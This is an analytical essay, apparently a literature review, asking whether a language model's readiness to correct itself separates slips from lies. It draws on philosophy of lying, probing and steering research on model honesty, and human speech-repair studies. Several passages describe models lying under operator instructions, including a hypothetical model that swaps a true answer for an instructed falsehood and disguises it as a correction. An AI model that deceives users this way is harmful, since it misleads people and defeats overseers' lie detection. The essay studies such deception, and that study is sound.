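# Does self-correction separate slips from lies in language models?

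## What is a slip, what is a lie, and what does the repair test ask?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers train it on a large amount of writing, then train it further to answer questions. Its answers are usually fluent but sometimes wrong. Researchers call many of these errors hallucinations, a term that covers confident false statements with quite different causes. Some of these statements contradict something the same model gets right elsewhere, or something its internal states represent as it writes. When a person contradicts what they know, listeners may take it for a slip of the tongue or a lie. One clue is whether the speaker notices the error and takes it back. We don't yet know whether this clue works for language models.

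Suppose a model answers "Canberra" whenever it is asked directly for the capital of Australia, but midway through a long two-week itinerary for a user, it writes that the trip begins in "Sydney, the capital". Real transcripts come close to this hypothetical case. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) prints the answer of a very small model, which names Canberra correctly in one sentence. A further-trained version also names Canberra, but continues for a paragraph and places the city on the northern coast, with over three million people. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) prints replies to a question about the capital of Greece. Two short ones give Athens, while a long one states that Athens is the capital but still gives Thessaloniki as its answer. A transcript in *Exploring the System 1 Thinking Capability of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) contains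 the words "Sydney, which is the capital", written by a model working out where the Opera House is. That remark may have been true, though, because Sydney is the capital of New South Wales.

### Four readings of one wrong word

The word "Sydney" alone doesn't show how it got into the itinerary. It may be a slip, an output that departs from what the speaker was set to say, with no aim to mislead. Someone who knows the capital and means to say Canberra can still say Sydney. Corder (1967), in *The Significance of Learner's Errors*, attributed such failures to memory lapses, tiredness and strong emotion, and held that they show no defect in the speaker's knowledge of the language. He wrote that speakers normally notice them at once and can correct them with more or less complete assurance. Corder was writing about language teaching and wanted to separate slips from gaps in a learner's knowledge,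 not from lies. Cognitive scientists similarly distinguish competence, the underlying capacity, from performance, the way it is exercised on one occasion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies this distinction to models and warns that one failure does not prove a capacity absent, so a single "Sydney" does not show that the model doesn't know the capital is Canberra.

A wrong statement may also be an honest false belief, meaning that it matches what the speaker believes when making it. A correct answer to the direct question does not rule this out, because a model's stored knowledge can differ from its momentary belief. Its stored knowledge is what it answers correctly when someone asks directly in a separate exchange. Its momentary belief is what its internal states show, as it gives an answer, about whether that answer is correct. Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their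 Mistakes?*, use requests such as naming a politician born in New York City. A model names Hillary Clinton, but when the researchers ask it in a fresh exchange where Clinton was born, its answer contradicts the first one. This shows what the model has stored, but not what it believed when it named her.

Recall can fail too. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) tested 16 models on quiz questions and found that supplying the opening fragment of the right answer was enough to correct many of their errors. The headline results exclude questions where the fragment would have been the whole answer. A model in that state has stored "Canberra" but cannot retrieve it, and "Sydney" may be the best answer it can give at that moment. According to *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), a change of context also easily alters what a model appears to believe, and models readily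 take the description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. If the user wanted the itinerary in the voice of a muddled tourist, "Sydney" is hardly the model's own claim.

The model may instead have known that the answer was Canberra and written Sydney because the falsehood served some purpose. That would be a lie, a statement that the speaker believes is false but presents as true. This explanation is more plausible if the operator's instructions told the model to sell Sydney tours by any means. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) uses similar instructions in its experiments, either ordering a model to mislead or giving it a role such as salesperson. It uses the word "lying" only for cases where the model knows the true answer and has an incentive to give a false one. An ordinary itinerary contains no obvious incentive, which makes a lie less likely but doesn't rule it out.

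The remaining possibility is that the model was indifferent to whether the statement was true. It named a famous city and added "the capital" because a flattering phrase fitted there, not because of any belief about capitals. This may be the most natural of the four accounts for a system built to continue text. It is hard to classify as a slip or a lie, because nothing went wrong between intention and output, and the model was not hiding a belief.

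### Must a liar intend to deceive?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) finds no universally accepted definition of lying. Traditionally, to lie is to make a statement that one believes false to another person, intending that person to believe it true. The statement need not actually be false. In a story by Sartre, a prisoner tells his guards that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery, believing him to be somewhere else. The comrade happens to be in the cemetery, but the prisoner has still lied. Because lying depends on what the speaker believes, much of the research on lying models examines what they represent internally and not just whether their answers are wrong.

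Deception is broader than lying. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) gives the standard view that deceiving someone means intentionally causing them to have a false belief. A footballer can do that with a feint, and a speaker can do it by leaving something out.

The main dispute is whether lying requires an intention to deceive. Thomas Carson describes a student who tells the dean that he did not cheat. The student knows the dean won't believe him and doesn't want to be believed, but he denies it because the dean punishes only those who confess. Carson also describes a frightened witness who gives false testimony that he does not mean anyone to believe. Carson holds that both are lying, since both vouch for something they believe is false. Some opponents reply that the two do intend to deceive, while others reply that a statement made under threat is not a genuine assertion.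 Defining a lie as a statement that the speaker believes is false but puts forward as true leaves this dispute open, and covers both the student and the ordinary liar.

Whether lying requires an intent to deceive has practical consequences for research on language models. Intentions are harder to establish than beliefs, so a researcher who drops the intent requirement has less to prove. But without that requirement, a simple definition of lying also covers some slips. Someone who means to say Canberra but says Sydney has said something she believes is false, in a setting where others rely on her word, so she would count as having lied. Jennifer Saul, who rejects the intent requirement, avoids this by excluding speakers who are the victim of "linguistic error/malapropism" from her definition. The exception is sensible, but it provides no method for identifying those speakers, so a test for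 slips would have to supply one.

Philosophers also disagree about whether indifference to truth can count as lying. Carson thinks it is enough that the speaker does not believe the statement is true, and Seana Shiffrin counts people as liars if they assert without qualification something they are agnostic about. For models, there is good reason to keep lying and indifference apart, since a lying model represents the truth and withholds it, so its internal states should differ from those of an indifferent one.

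In AI research, *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) defines a lie as any statement that the model generating it believes is false. The definition doesn't require deceptive intent, so a model that obeys the instruction "respond incorrectly" has lied. It doesn't require awareness at the time of writing either, so a model that generally knows a fact but misstates it in a moment of confusion has also lied. It excludes genuine errors, where the model behaves across many contexts as though the false thing were true. By this standard, the itinerary contains a lie on almost any reading. The definition suits people building lie detectors because it picks out the false statements that an overseer could in principle catch with access to the model and no outside knowledge. But it doesn't help anyone who wants to know whether the model slipped or lied,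 because it counts both as lies.

By contrast, *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) treats a wrong answer as an ordinary error unless there is separate evidence of an attempt to mislead, so it would count the itinerary as an error. Because the same sentence can count as a lie in one study and a mistake in another, comparisons between their rates need care.

### How a model writes, and how researchers look inside

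A model writes in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. At every step it processes the whole text so far, including the user's message and its own output, and computes a probability for each token that could come next. The software picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. The model cannot delete tokens, so once it has written "Sydney", that word is part of the input for every later word, and any correction has to come as further text. In this sense a model always rereads what it has written, but this doesn't mean that anything in the process checks whether the earlier words are true. Many newer models write out their reasoning before the answer, and corrections often appear there. Yang and Jia left such models out of their study, noting that they retract frequently but also go over alternatives redundantly.

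A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and each layer produces long lists of numbers called activations, which carry the information the model is using at that point. Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025), in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, converted the activations at each layer into a preference between two candidate answers to questions about capital cities. In 42 of the items, the wrong candidate was the most populous city, as with Chicago against Springfield for Illinois. One mid-sized model favoured the big city in its middle layers and the true capital in its later ones. The smallest model tested favoured the big city throughout, and the largest favoured the capital throughout. Sydney and Canberra are the same kind of pair. A model can favour a wrong answer for part of its computation and switch to the right one before it outputs a word,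 and it is easy to imagine that it sometimes fails to switch.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read some property, such as truth, from activations. Yang and Jia paired half of a set of quiz questions with right answers and half with wrong ones, and recorded the activations just after each answer. They then fitted a linear rule, a weighted sum of the activations, to separate the two groups, and applied it to the model's own answers. If such a probe were run on the itinerary just after "Sydney", it would score how closely the model's state resembled its state after correct answers. This score is the usual evidence of momentary belief, but it is indirect, because a classifier may find a pattern the model doesn't use, and even a sound probe does not reveal a motive. Probes and outputs sometimes differ on whether a statement is true, which has led some researchers to conclude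 that models lie. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, question that conclusion and ask whether the difference can arise in other ways.

Steering tests whether the model uses the pattern. Yang and Jia average the activations after correct answers and subtract the average after incorrect ones, which gives a vector that points from "wrong" towards "right". They add this vector to the activations at the last token of an answer, or subtract it, and let the model continue. If this changes how often the model takes back its answers, the direction has some causal influence on what the model does.

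Natural errors don't always occur when researchers need them, so researchers often use planted errors, which are mistakes they insert into text the model treats as its own earlier output. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) presents the same mistake in two ways, once inside the model's own output and once as material from outside. If a model catches the mistake only when it comes from outside, it evidently had the knowledge to catch it in its own output. This method gives researchers tight control, but the planted word is not a slip because the model never produced it, and the model's response may not carry over to errors it makes itself.

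### The repair test

The repair test is a proposal for classifying outputs like "Sydney". It counts an output as a slip if three things hold:

- the model represents one thing;
- it outputs another;
- it would correct the output, without anyone prompting it to check, if it registered the conflict.

The word "represents" can be read in two ways. If stored knowledge is enough, the itinerary easily meets that condition, and so does every honest false belief that a direct question would have corrected. If the model must represent Canberra as the capital at the moment of writing, the condition is much stricter and can be checked only with something like a probe.

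The correction has to be unprompted because a user who asks "are you sure?" has already pointed the model to a possible error. The last condition describes a disposition, so it can be met even if no correction occurs. It rests on the idea that a speaker who slipped wants the error corrected while a liar wants it to stand, though there are exceptions in both cases.

The term "self-correction" usually covers four steps that matter separately here. Detection is internal and occurs when something registers that "Sydney" conflicts with the monitoring standard. That standard is whatever the output is compared against, perhaps the message the model was set to deliver or a belief about Australia. Interruption is the break in the text, where the itinerary stops before the harbour cruise. Retraction is the acknowledgement that the answer is wrong, and Yang and Jia count it whether or not a right answer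 follows. Repair replaces the faulty output with a better one.

Each of these steps can happen without the next. A model can register the conflict and still go on to the harbour cruise. It can break off and change the subject. It can write that Sydney is wrong and the capital is Melbourne, which retracts the error without repairing it. It can also call Canberra the capital on day nine without mentioning day one, which gives the right answer without retracting the wrong one. In *Self-Correction Bench*, adding "Wait" after a model's erroneous output made correction far more common without further training. This means many of those models could correct the error but had not begun to.

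A reader of the finished itinerary can see an interruption, a retraction or a repair, but can't tell that the model detected an error unless one of these follows. If the reply continues past "Sydney" without comment, the model may not have registered the conflict, in which case the lack of a correction is no evidence about its disposition to correct. The model fails the test only if it registered the conflict and let the word stand.

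## Why would readiness to correct an error show that it was a slip?

The repair test rests on the idea that speakers want their slips corrected and their lies left standing. Imagine applying it to a travel agent who knows Australia well but tells a client that the trip begins in "Sydney, the capital". In steps, the argument behind the test runs:

1. A sincere speaker aims to say what they believe.
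2. A monitor, meaning some process that checks the speaker's own output, compares the output with that aim.
3. On noticing a mismatch, the speaker corrects the output towards the belief.
4. A liar aims at the mismatch and so lets it stand.
5. So a speaker who is ready to correct a statement they disbelieve has slipped, and a speaker who is not ready to correct it has lied.

The four premises are roughly true of ordinary conversation, but all of them have exceptions.

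### Does a sincere speaker aim to say what they believe?

The philosopher Santiago Amaya, in *The Argument from Slips*, defines a slip as an action contrary to a governing intention. For example, someone calls their partner by their child's name, or drives home from work to the house they have just moved out of. They know the right name or address, are able to get it right, and haven't changed their mind. The travel agent fits this description if she meant to say Canberra. The intention governing her sentence is to say one particular thing, and her belief matters because a sincere speaker chooses to say what she believes is true.

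A speaker can intend to say something they don't believe without being dishonest. Pepp, in *Truth Serum, Liar Serum, and Some Problems about Saying what You Think*, describes an anxious dinner host who knows that his guest Isaac is a vegetarian and has cooked accordingly. He notices that nobody is passing Isaac the steak, and announces that Isaac might like some meat. He meant to say this, though in a calmer moment he would disagree with it, and Pepp holds that he is not lying. In a more familiar case, from Pacific Standard's *Why We Misspeak*, people asked how many of each animal Moses took on the ark tend to answer "two", although the man in the story was Noah. Checking either remark against what the speaker knows would reveal the error, but checking it only against what they planned to say would not.

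It can also be unclear what a person believes. Pepp discusses a British professor whose hiring decisions show an unconscious belief that British degrees are better than foreign ones, although she has weighed the evidence and consciously judges them equal. Hoping to prevent funding cuts, she tells a newspaper that British universities are the best in the world. Pepp thinks she is lying, even though the claim matches her unconscious belief. Taking it back would bring her closer to her considered judgement but further from the belief that guides her conduct. Unnsteinsson gives unconscious states a larger role, arguing in *How to Express Implicit Attitudes* that they can settle whether an utterance is sincere. The same difficulty arises when a language model's stored knowledge and momentary belief disagree, so anyone applying the repair test has to specify which of them a correction should move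 towards.

### The liar who blurts out the truth

People catch some slips before saying them aloud. Amaya, in *Slip-Proof Actions*, takes this as evidence that speakers edit their words before voicing them. Psychologists have competing theories of how this monitoring works, but the argument depends mainly on what speakers check their words against, which could be the message they intend or what they believe. The two usually coincide for a sincere speaker but conflict for a liar, which produces the most serious counterexample to the argument.

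Suppose a woman is hiding her brother in the cellar, and she plans to tell the police that he is in Leeds. But the cellar has been on her mind all morning, and when they ask where he is, she says, "He's in the cellar... in Leeds, I mean." She notices the mistake and corrects it at once, without prompting. According to Amaya, people typically recognise a slip quickly and with surprise, and can easily correct it once they notice. She fits this whole description, and she did slip, because "cellar" was not what she meant to say, but her correction replaced a true statement with a lie.

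A police officer who treated self-correction as a sign of honesty would believe the wrong half of the woman's sentence. The third premise, that speakers correct towards their beliefs, fails. The woman and the honest travel agent both correct towards what they set out to say. This is also what they believe only if they are sincere, which is what the listener is trying to establish. He therefore needs evidence about the speaker's beliefs, independent of the repair, to tell whether she went from something she disbelieves to something she believes or the other way.

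The same could happen with a language model whose operator has told it to present Sydney as Australia's capital. It might write "Canberra" out of habit and then replace it with "Sydney". A reader who doesn't know Australia would see an ordinary correction. The repair test can handle this case if the researcher applies it to each word separately. Only "Sydney" contradicts the model's belief, so it is the only word to classify, and the model shows no readiness to take it back. But a researcher who merely counts corrections would treat this one as evidence against lying.

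If the monitor instead compares speech with belief, it will detect a mismatch in every deliberate lie as well as in slips. The woman's "Leeds" conflicts with what she believes each time she says it. Only the speaker's response could then distinguish a slip from a lie, so an internal signal that a model has contradicted itself does not show which occurred.

The monitor can also be wrong. Pepp imagines a jewel thief who mistakenly believes that her interrogators have given her a truth serum, which she thinks makes true statements feel false to the speaker. She names a false hiding place and concludes that she has probably revealed the real one. Pepp still counts her statement as a lie. If the thief then changed her answer, she would be taking back a lie because she mistook it for the truth.

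### Changes of mind and changes of heart

Amaya observes that noticing a slip is often enough to correct it. The speaker doesn't have to fight an urge, as someone with a compulsion would, and usually just tries again. This supports the idea that people correct slips when they notice them, but they also correct errors that aren't slips. A travel agent who honestly thought Sydney was Australia's capital might remember halfway through her sentence that it is Canberra. She would correct herself just as quickly, and she would also be replacing something false with something true.

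We can separate her from the agent who slipped with a distinction from Elizabeth Anscombe's book *Intention* (1957). A man shops from a list while a detective follows him, writing down what he puts in his basket. If butter is on the man's list but he picks up margarine, his mistake is one of performance, and he corrects it by changing what is in the basket. If the detective writes "butter" when the man has taken margarine, the mistake is one of judgement. As the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the detective corrects it by changing his list, and philosophers now call this a difference in "direction of fit". Frost (2012) notes in a dissertation developing Anscombe's distinction that it is usually understood this way.

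An agent who slipped made a mistake in performance. She believed the right answer all along, so she changes only the word. If she was misinformed, she made a mistake in judgement and has to change her belief before she changes the word. The transcripts of the two conversations could be identical, so telling the cases apart requires knowing what the agent believed when she said "Sydney". For a model, that means measuring its momentary belief at the wrong answer, before the correction begins. A liar who sticks to her plan has made neither kind of mistake, because she said what she intended to say.

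Anscombe treated mistakes in performance as rare. In *Agency and Mistakes*, Amaya objects that they are at least as common as weakness of will, which philosophers have written about far more. His example is someone who decides in the morning to have a milkshake for lunch, walks to the usual salad bar while thinking about work, and remembers the milkshake only after finishing the salad. In *Out of Habit*, Amaya presents such cases as a challenge to the view that beliefs guide whatever people do with an intention.

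The philosopher Roy Sorensen explains slips differently, as the result of shallow beliefs and desires that conflict with a person's more reflective ones. On his account, the agent who says "Sydney" might shallowly believe it for a moment, which would make a slip harder to distinguish from an honest false belief. Amaya replies that explanations of this type often seem ad hoc. A sudden desire for salad would explain the walk to the salad bar, but the person's habit of going there explains it better and fits the rest of their behaviour. His reply is persuasive in the salad bar case, where the habit can be observed. It is harder to apply to a language model, because a strong association between "Australia" and "Sydney" could be described as either a habit or a shallow belief.

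Liars sometimes recant, too. A witness tells a court that a stranger started the fire, then sees the mother of the accused in the gallery and says, "No, that's not true. It was me." Another witness might do the same because he expects the next question to expose him. Both correct themselves without being asked to check their answers, and both move from a falsehood to what they believe, so the direction of the correction doesn't identify them as liars.

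Correcting a slip differs from recanting a lie in what came before. People who slip go wrong without changing their minds, and the correction carries out an intention they had throughout. A witness who lies and later recants knew before he spoke that his statement conflicted with what he believed, and he let it stand. His motive changed afterwards. Strictly, then, he fails the repair test, but anyone who has only the transcript will think he passed. The effort involved may offer a clue, since recanting is usually hard for a liar and correcting a slip rarely is. But a liar who expects to be caught loses little by recanting, and can always claim to have misspoken.

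### Do liars aim at the mismatch?

Some liars aim to say something false. In one of Pepp's examples, guards ask a woman where her friend, an escaped prisoner, is hiding. Any false location will do, so if she learned that he had just moved to the place she was about to name, she would presumably name another. Pepp contrasts her with a man who joins a boastful conversation and claims to have earned a PhD at the age of ten. He wants to make that specific claim and would be just as satisfied if it were true. He accepts that the claim is false, but its falsity isn't his aim, and Pepp thinks that many lies, perhaps most, are like his.

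To explain the difference, Pepp draws on Michael Bratman, a philosopher of action, who holds that trying to do something normally involves being prepared to adjust in response to signs of success or failure. Someone trying to hit a moving target will shift their aim as the target moves. A marathon runner knows that the race will wear down her shoes, but she isn't trying to wear them down. If they are holding up well near the end, she won't change her stride to scuff them.

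This is probably the best support that philosophy offers the repair test. If people adjust towards what they are trying to do, their corrections are evidence of their aims. It also shows that the fourth premise is too strong. The man with the imaginary PhD leaves his claim alone because it does what he wanted, not because he was trying to make his words differ from his beliefs. A weaker premise would cover him: a liar's false statement serves the liar's purpose, so that purpose gives no reason to correct it.

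The weaker premise also applies to indifferent speakers, who have no reason to correct a false statement either. An uncorrected error therefore doesn't show whether the speaker was lying or indifferent, which is a serious limitation when the speaker is a language model.

### Slips that nobody corrects

Many slips go uncorrected because nobody notices them. Amaya points out that slips tend to look like competent performances, both to the person making them and to anyone who doesn't know what that person intended. The driver may reach the old driveway before noticing the mistake. When people substitute one word for another, the wrong word almost always belongs to the same grammatical category and usually has a related meaning. "Sydney" in place of "Canberra" fits this pattern and reads smoothly, but so would a plausible lie. The repair test allows for unnoticed slips because it requires only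 a disposition to correct.

Philosophers have studied similar problems with dispositions in general. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever strikes it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), it seems that an object need not behave in any particular way to have its dispositions. Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, discusses why the obvious definition of a fragile glass, as one that would break if struck, fails. Suppose a sorcerer has resolved to protect a fragile glass by changing its internal structure the instant anything strikes it. The glass is fragile now, but it would not break if struck. Lewis calls such a disposition finkish because it disappears in the circumstances that should reveal it.

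A disposition is masked when it is still present but something stops it from showing. Arsenic remains poisonous when someone takes it with an antidote, even though it doesn't kill them. Similarly, a newsreader might give the wrong city, notice, and be about to correct herself when the producer cuts to the weather. She is as ready to correct the error as she would be with another ten seconds of airtime. A model might reach a length limit, or have instructions to fill in a form that leaves no room for comments. So a speaker who registers a conflict but doesn't correct the wrong word may still have been disposed to correct it.

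The answer is less clear when the obstacle is internal. In *Unfinkable dispositions*, Handfield adapts a suggestion by Sungho Choi that nothing intrinsic to an object can mask its dispositions or make them finkish. On this view, if something within the object reliably prevents the behaviour, the object doesn't have the disposition. Other philosophers think that internal masks are possible.

Suppose developers rewarded smooth, confident prose until a model stopped interrupting itself. On Handfield's view, this training has removed the model's disposition to correct errors, much as annealing makes a glass joint less fragile. Its errors would then fail the repair test, though nothing about them suggests an aim to mislead. On the opposing view, the model still has the disposition but it is masked, so the errors could pass. That seems fairer to the model, but it would let anyone excuse any model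 that doesn't correct itself by supposing that its disposition is masked.

A natural test is to remove whatever may be masking the model's readiness to correct its error and see whether corrections appear. Adding "Wait" after an error, as *Self-Correction Bench* did, might do this. But the added word may also give the model a readiness to correct that it didn't have before, in which case a correction wouldn't show that the original error was a slip.

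### Part of what a slip is, or only evidence of one?

The repair test could rest on a stronger or a weaker claim. The stronger claim is that readiness to correct is part of the definition of a slip, so an error the speaker wouldn't correct is not a slip. The weaker claim is that readiness to correct is evidence of a slip, as a fever is evidence of an infection.

Amaya seems to make the stronger claim when he calls quick and easy correction a "distinguishing mark" of slips. But his definition depends on the governing intention, and he says only that noticing the mistake is "often enough" to correct it. In *Slip-Proof Actions*, he presents quick recognition, surprise and easy correction as observable signs that help researchers identify slips, which is closer to the weaker claim.

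Ordinary cases also favour the weaker claim, that readiness to correct an error is only evidence of a slip. A tired clerk writes last year's date on a form in January, notices, and can't be bothered to change it. He has obviously slipped, but on the stronger claim he hasn't. To exclude the agent who was misinformed and the witness who recanted, a supporter of the stronger claim would also have to add a condition about what the speaker believed and intended at the time. That condition would then do most to distinguish slips from other errors. If the weaker claim is right, the strength of the evidence depends on how often slips lead to correction and how often other errors do, and researchers have to measure both.

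The stronger claim could help researchers identify a language model's aim, but not whether the model was honest. Researchers can't simply trust a model's own report of what it intended. Borrowing from Bratman, one could propose instead that a model aims to answer "Canberra" if it consistently steers its output back to "Canberra" whenever it strays. Researchers could observe that directly, without first finding a separate intention. But a model that consistently steered back to "Sydney" because its operator had instructed it to would aim to answer "Sydney" in the same sense.

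### What could stand in for intention in a model?

If a slip is a departure from what the speaker was set to say, something in the model has to determine what it was set to say. One candidate is the probabilities it computes for the next token. A model might give "Canberra" a probability of 95%, and the software might still pick "Sydney" by chance. Hilary Putnam compared slips of the tongue to faults in the printing device of a Turing machine, an idealised computer. Picking "Sydney" by chance is about as close as a language model comes to such a fault.

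Amaya thinks human slips are side effects of an efficient mind rather than glitches. In his account, only part of what a person knows comes to mind at any moment, and habits and familiar associations fill in the rest. A model that writes "Sydney" because the city is strongly associated with Australia would be closer to this account. In that case, however, the model's probabilities favour "Sydney", so the output doesn't depart from them.

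A better candidate is an internal representation of what the coming text will say, formed before the model writes it. If researchers found that a model had settled on "Canberra" as its next point but then wrote "Sydney", the error would resemble a failure to carry out a plan. They would also need to show that this representation normally guides the writing, because a model can represent Canberra without being about to mention it. The user's request for an accurate itinerary could also serve as a standard, and it is much easier to identify. But accuracy is the user's purpose, and researchers would still need to establish whether the model has adopted it.

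A sceptic will reply that nothing in a language model plays the role of an intention. People can intend to do something long before they take any step towards it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on intention gives the example of someone who intends to write a book review but has yet to open the book. A language model, by contrast, has no ongoing projects between conversations. During a conversation it computes likely continuations, and it produces "Sydney" by the same process that would have produced "Canberra", so only the reader's expectations make one of them an error.

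The sceptic can explain the corrections in the same way. Human writing contains many mistakes followed by apologies and better answers, so a program trained to continue human writing will reproduce that pattern. Amaya argues that behaviour has to qualify as action before it can count as an agent's mistake, and the sceptic denies that a model's output is action. On this view the model never slips, because it never intends to say anything, and it can't lie in any sense that requires an intention.

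A speaker with intentions and a good imitator of such speakers could write the same correction, so the text alone can't show whether the error was a slip. But a model that learned from human text may still have an internal state that holds a target fixed and pulls the output back towards it. Researchers can look for such states by reading and altering the model's activations. If they find none, the repair test could still separate the errors that a model tends to reverse from those that it builds on, but "slip" would be only a metaphor for the errors it reverses.

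## How do people detect and repair their own speech errors?

People form intentions before they speak, so their slips show how self-correction works when there is an intention to correct towards. Speakers leave about half of their errors uncorrected, so an uncorrected error is not strong evidence of a lie.

Levelt (1983), in *Monitoring and self-repair in speech*, analysed recordings of 53 Dutch adults describing patterns of coloured dots joined by lines. Each person described 53 patterns and was told to be clear enough for a listener to draw them from the tape. The 2,809 descriptions contained 959 repairs, about one for every three descriptions, and the number per person ranged from 1 to 49. Describing dots isn't much like ordinary talk, but because Levelt knew the colour of every dot, he could find the errors that speakers left alone as well as the ones they corrected. That is hard in normal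 conversation, where only the speaker knows what they meant to say.

### From the wrong word to the right one

One of Levelt's speakers said, in translation, "Go from left again to, uh..., from pink again to blue." The speaker stops two words after the wrong word, "left", says "uh", then goes back to "from" and replaces "left" with "pink". Levelt calls the "uh" an editing term. Other editing terms are "no", "sorry" and "I mean".

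Recordings don't capture the moment when a speaker notices an error, so researchers infer it from when the speaker stops. Levelt proposed a Main Interruption Rule, under which speakers stop as soon as they detect trouble, allowing for a reaction time of 200 milliseconds or less. They don't wait for the end of the phrase, and some stop mid-word, as when one speaker broke off halfway through "yellow" and said "orange" instead.

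Levelt found one exception. Speakers tend to finish a word if the word itself is not wrong. They cut the word short in 23% of repairs to outright errors, but in only 7% of repairs to words that were correct but vague or ambiguous. Levelt suggests that speakers avoid breaking off a correct word because doing so would signal to the listener that it is wrong.

The rule alone doesn't explain most of the errors, because speakers finished 77% of the wrong words they later repaired. Levelt assumes they hadn't yet noticed these errors. *Theories of monitoring and the timing of repairs in spontaneous speech* casts doubt on this assumption. In its sample of 1,525 repairs by 61 callers to a radio talk show, many corrections followed the break in speech sooner than any existing theory predicted. The paper concludes that people can plan a correction while they are still talking. If so, speakers may notice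 a wrong word but keep talking until the replacement is ready, so continuing past an error doesn't show that they missed it.

Errors accounted for 42% of Levelt's repairs, while another 30% replaced or expanded something that was already correct, as when a speaker changed "a blue spot" to "a blue disc". Speakers used an editing term, such as "no" or "sorry", in 62% of error repairs but in only 28% of these refinements. "No" and "sorry" mostly accompanied error repairs, and the Dutch word for "thus" never did. Levelt cites a suggestion by Du Bois that in English "I mean" marks an outright mistake and "rather" marks a closer approximation, as in "lease, or rather, sublease". But neither phrase guarantees that the new words are true, since the woman hiding her brother in the cellar also said "I mean".

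The use of "uh" depends more on timing. It made up 70% of the editing terms speakers used when they broke off inside the wrong word, but 21% when they had already gone on to other words. Levelt interprets "uh" as a symptom of recent trouble.

Speakers usually stay close to the original wording when they correct an error, and more often start afresh when they refine what they said. Levelt also found that a correction sounds right if the speaker could have finished the interrupted phrase and joined the correction to it with "and". "To the right is a green, a blue node" sounds right because "to the right is a green node and a blue node" is grammatical, whereas "To the right is a green node, uh a blue" does not. Similar rules govern how an answer fits a question. Levelt thought this was because speakers deal with their own words much as they deal with somebody else's.

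### Listening to one's own speech

That idea is the basis of his theory of monitoring, the perceptual loop. The speaker first forms a message, for instance that the next dot is blue, then finds the words and builds the sentence. This produces inner speech, a plan of the sounds to come. The system that normally understands other people's speech interprets this plan, and then the words spoken aloud. A monitor compares the result with the original message and signals an error if the message was BLUE but the words mean red. The same monitor can check grammar, loudness and whether a listener might misunderstand.

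The monitoring standard here is mainly the intended message, so a lie that comes out as planned gives Levelt's monitor nothing to report.

Levelt favoured the loop partly because it uses an ability people already have, spotting mistakes in other people's speech. He also argued that a monitor with direct access to word choice should catch a wrong word at once, but speakers often say several more words before stopping. The second argument is weaker if speakers can keep talking while they prepare a correction, as the radio callers seem to have done.

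There is good evidence that people check their words before saying them. Roelofs (2020), in *Self-Monitoring in Speaking*, notes that speakers sometimes stop within 100 to 150 milliseconds of an error, which is too soon for them to have heard it. They also detect errors when loud noise drowns out their voice. In an experiment by Motley, Camden and Baars, people read word pairs under conditions that encouraged them to swap the first sounds. They made fewer swaps when the result would be obscene, as with "hit shed", than when it would be harmless. Their skin responses, a measure of arousal, were also larger for the risky pairs. Apparently they noticed the obscenity before saying it and suppressed it. These findings show that something checks inner speech, but not that the comprehension system does it.

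### Competition as a warning sign

A speaker might also detect errors without listening. In *Is comprehension necessary for error detection?* (2011), Nozari, Dell and Schwartz propose a monitor based on the production process itself. Psychologists already had evidence from other tasks that a frontal brain region, the anterior cingulate cortex, responds when two actions compete. *Towards a New Model of Verbal Monitoring* traces the theory to brain imaging that found the same region involved when words compete.

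Suppose someone has to name a picture of a cat. In the model, as Roelofs describes it, the picture activates features of meaning such as FELINE and ANIMAL. These activate "cat", but ANIMAL also activates "dog". After eight time steps, the model selects the most active word and measures the conflict, which is higher when the two most active words are closer in activation. There is little conflict if "cat" finishes on 0.8 and "dog" on 0.2, but a lot if they finish on 0.50 and 0.45, because the wrong word could easily have been selected. The selected word then activates its sounds, and after eight more steps the model chooses among them in the same way. If the conflict at either stage passes a threshold, the monitor treats the response as an error.

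This monitor responds to how closely other words compete with the chosen one, not to whether the chosen word is right, so it can raise a false alarm over a correct word and miss an error that had little competition. If a travel agent said "Sydney" when "Canberra" was a close competitor, the monitor would detect the conflict. If habit had made "Sydney" a much stronger candidate, the monitor would miss the error, although she might still catch it by hearing herself say it. This is consistent with Nozari's theory, which covers only the monitoring of inner speech while someone is talking. Both sides agree that people can also catch errors by listening to what they say aloud.

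### What aphasia and timing can decide

The two theories can be tested in people with aphasia, an impairment of language caused by brain damage. If people detect errors by understanding their own speech, those who understand speech badly should also be bad at detecting their errors. If people rely on conflict instead, detection should depend more on how well they produce words.

Clinical observations give the perceptual loop some support. Roelofs points out that people with Wernicke's aphasia, who have trouble understanding speech, are less aware of their language problems than people with Broca's aphasia. People with conduction aphasia understand speech well, and they typically make repeated attempts at a word they got wrong.

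Studies that measured comprehension and error detection in the same people have often failed to find the expected link between them. *Phonological errors in aphasic naming* (1995) concluded that some or all of its patients did not reliably use comprehension to monitor their speech. The conflict model has done better, successfully predicting which kinds of error 29 people with aphasia would detect while naming pictures, according to *Role of the lateral prefrontal cortex in speech monitoring*. Nozari reports that detection correlated strongly with production skill but not significantly with comprehension. Patients with weak connections between meanings and words detected few errors of meaning, and those with weak connections between words and sounds detected few errors of sound. The theory explains this pattern well because weak connections leave the right word barely ahead of its competitors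 even when it is selected, so close competition no longer indicates an error.

Roelofs replies that monitoring requires a comparison as well as comprehension, so damage to the comparison could leave someone who understands speech but misses their own errors. Damage that affects hearing but spares inner speech can leave someone who understands speech poorly but still catches their own errors. One woman with severe auditory agnosia was poor at identifying sounds such as typing or a cow mooing, but she was fairly good at picking out pictures whose names rhymed, and she still monitored her own speech. Roelofs also cites a study by Dean and colleagues, which found a correlation between comprehension and monitoring in 48 people with aphasia after a stroke.

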